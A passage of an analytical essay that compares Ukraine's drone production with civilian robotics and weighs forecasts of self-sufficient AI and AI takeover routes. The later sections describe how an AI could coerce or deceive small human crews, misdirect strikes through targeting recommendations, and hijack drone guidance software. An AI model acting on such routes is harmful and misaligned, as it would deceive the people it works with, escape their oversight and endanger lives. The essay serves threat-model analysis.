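Waymo's rides grew about as fast as Ukraine's supply of ground robots, so once civilian robots work, they don't always spread more slowly than military ones. The bigger difference is how long buyers wait for them to work. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. An army would have bought the software at 99 per cent instead of waiting for it to improve.

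### What armed drones leave undone

Flying into a target is easier than handling objects, partly because the explosive makes up for a small error in aim. Lee points out that robots dance well because dancing is mostly physics, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Better software for attacking tanks wouldn't enable a robot to thread a cable through a wall.

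Civilian industry also supplied the parts and the first designs for Ukraine's drones. A Noahpinion article argues convincingly that drones now dominate warfare, and it traces China's advantage to its civilian factories. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors because it sells so many electric cars and electronic goods. A country whose armed forces are the main peacetime buyers of such parts couldn't match that output. Military demand can therefore scale up production of a machine quickly when civilian industry already makes its parts in bulk, but no civilian industry yet makes parts for robot hands in bulk.

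People are still involved in every step. Ukraine probably needed 7,500 to 17,500 people to assemble and fly its FPV drones in 2025. If the same number drove the lorries, charged the batteries, fitted the warheads and made repairs, which is a guess, the total would be 15,000 to 35,000, not counting workers in the Chinese factories that made the parts. That is still few people for a force that used about 8,000 FPV drones a day, and far fewer than it takes to keep AI systems running.

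### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI systems could probably carry on and grow for centuries. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

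Cotra expects companies to automate mental and physical work in parallel while AI gets much better at learning new tasks. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way. She also allows for a route without robots, in which very capable AI designs tiny self-replicating machines, but the war provides no evidence about that route.

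Lee thinks that, apart from their software, humanoid robots have hands without the touch and precision of human ones, and that the robots wear out too soon. If a motor in the elbow grinds down after a week, he says, the robot won't pay for itself. He expects cheaper specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job while a person does the rest, so people would remain necessary for a long time. He also thinks much industrial knowledge is unwritten, so if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will work it out by trial and error.

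Remotely operated robots offer a rough test of whether software or hardware holds robots back, because a human does the software's job. A $400 FPV drone is a formidable weapon with a skilled pilot, but good pilots are scarce, so better software would help a great deal. Ground robots also have human operators, yet they get stuck in ruts, shake their own parts loose and leave most of the loading to soldiers. This supports Lee's view for the kind of work an economy needs. The test can understate what the hardware can do, though, because the operator sees the world through a camera and an unreliable radio link.

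Lee's point about durability matters much less for weapons. An FPV drone lasts for one flight, yet the army finds it well worth the money. Lee concedes that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could make do with robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. He objects because he thinks an economy needs tens of millions, but a force meant only to coerce might need far fewer.

In the debate, Cotra asked whether to extrapolate a steady growth trend in robot production once robots are good enough. Lee replied that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable but repair costs are not. Ukraine's drone production is a reason for caution even about manufacturing forecasts. If its FPV output had kept growing at the 2024 rate, it would have reached almost 10 million in 2025, but the state's budget probably held it to about 3 million. An AI industry with more money and more use for robots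 might not slow down so soon.

Starship and Waymo may also be poor guides to the robots Cotra has in mind, because they share pavements and roads with the public. She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay automation of the AI industry by no more than a couple of years after the technology is ready, since the industry isn't heavily regulated and doesn't mainly serve consumers. A chip factory is like an army in that respect, but it is less tolerant of failure, because a clumsy robot could ruin expensive equipment. But power stations and mines, which the AI systems would also need, face plenty of regulation.

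### Weapons and AI takeover

Forethought cares about the speed of an industrial explosion because "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure". If robots build factories faster, AI could overthrow humanity sooner. It also expects rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap robot labour would make possible, and thinks the leading country could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

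In the first stage Forethought describes, AI would direct human workers, so it wouldn't need robots. The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones and follow the AI's advice in real time. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms, and another two from office workers moving to manual jobs. If so, an AI could do a great deal in the physical world through people who thought of it as a helpful manager.

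Cotra and Lee discussed a harsher version, in which an AI ran a society and people with earpieces did what it told them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots match people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra thinks it plausible that an AI civilisation could use millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because many small jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something the AI needs, someone has to be there. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary today. She wants researchers to track the number, because once it falls to thousands, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

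Drones make that kind of coercion easier. If 15,000 to 35,000 people can keep a large drone force in the air, an AI would have to win over or deceive fewer people than it would for a conventional army. Most of them would also know less about what they were doing. For example, a worker who solders flight controllers doesn't know who will fly the drone.

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and worked together. Drones suit that argument because an FPV pilot can fly only one at a time, while copies of a program could fly many at once. But a small drone can't carry a powerful computer, and a program on a distant server would need the same radio links that jamming cuts today.

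States might instead hand their forces over to AI themselves. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three stages of automation. At "adequacy", machines can keep an industry going at some pace without people. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She expects that once AI reaches supremacy in producing AI, every country will depend on a fully automated military, and takeover would then be trivial.

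Ukraine's drone force hasn't reached adequacy, because without people to charge the batteries and fit the warheads, attacks would stop almost at once. In Cotra's account, full military automation also comes after AI has mastered industry, so it would not close the physical gaps first. The drone record gives some reason to expect particular military tasks to be automated earlier, because armies accept machines that civilian buyers would reject. Still, a commenter on RussellThor's post doubted that fully fledged drone armies would have time to appear before advanced AI changed everything else.

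AI systems already affect how people use force. The US military's Maven system helps analysts find targets. An official told Steckler's sources that computer vision had raised the number of targets it could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the two figures are comparable, finding targets was no longer the bottleneck, and aircraft, munitions and human decisions probably limited the pace. A hostile AI in such a system could misdirect strikes without weapons of its own by recommending the wrong targets to officers too busy to check each one.

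An AI might also hijack existing weapons, but some would be much easier to take over than others. A fibre-optic drone accepts commands only through its cable, and the V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no outside link. Long-range drones with modems or Starlink terminals are more exposed, and so is the software that factories copy on to thousands of guidance modules. Altering that software could make the drones fail or hit the wrong target, but the AI would still need soldiers to load and launch them without noticing anything wrong.

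### Would a drone force win?

Drones have so far helped produce a costly stalemate in Ukraine rather than a quick victory. Noahpinion argues that they have made every other kind of military obsolete, and reports that they cause about 96 per cent of Russian casualties. Some of its numbers are doubtful. Its figure of around 60,000 FPV drones used by Ukraine each day implies 22 million a year, more than twice the highest forecast of Ukrainian output for 2026. It also concedes that nobody can yet hold territory without people, who hide in dugouts for months at a time. One reader commented that drones can defend land but not occupy it.

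Air power is another reason to doubt that drones would decide other wars. One person who replied to RussellThor considers the Russian and Ukrainian air forces weak, and compares the two countries to armies that fight with bayonets because they have run out of ammunition. A country that controlled the sky could bomb the workshops, depots and data centres that support a drone force. But destroying things is not enough to make a country do what the attacker wants. Steckler notes that the huge American and Israeli bombing campaign in Iran has struggled to produce strategic success, even with AI helping to find the targets.

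The stalemate may partly reflect how evenly matched the two armies are. In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and making 30 other strikes in half a day, according to participants' accounts quoted in Noahpinion. The NATO troops had parked in the open and barely hidden themselves. Exercises leave out much of real combat, but this one suggests that drones can be decisive against opponents who haven't prepared for them, and most police forces and many armies haven't.

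An AI that already controlled some factories and power stations might only need to defend them, and drones seem to favour the defender. But data centres depend on power lines, fuel and spare parts from far away. Ukraine's long-range drones regularly hit Russian refineries more than a thousand kilometres from the front, and people resisting an AI could buy cheap drones too. Unless the AI could repair the damage itself, it would need human crews, who could refuse.
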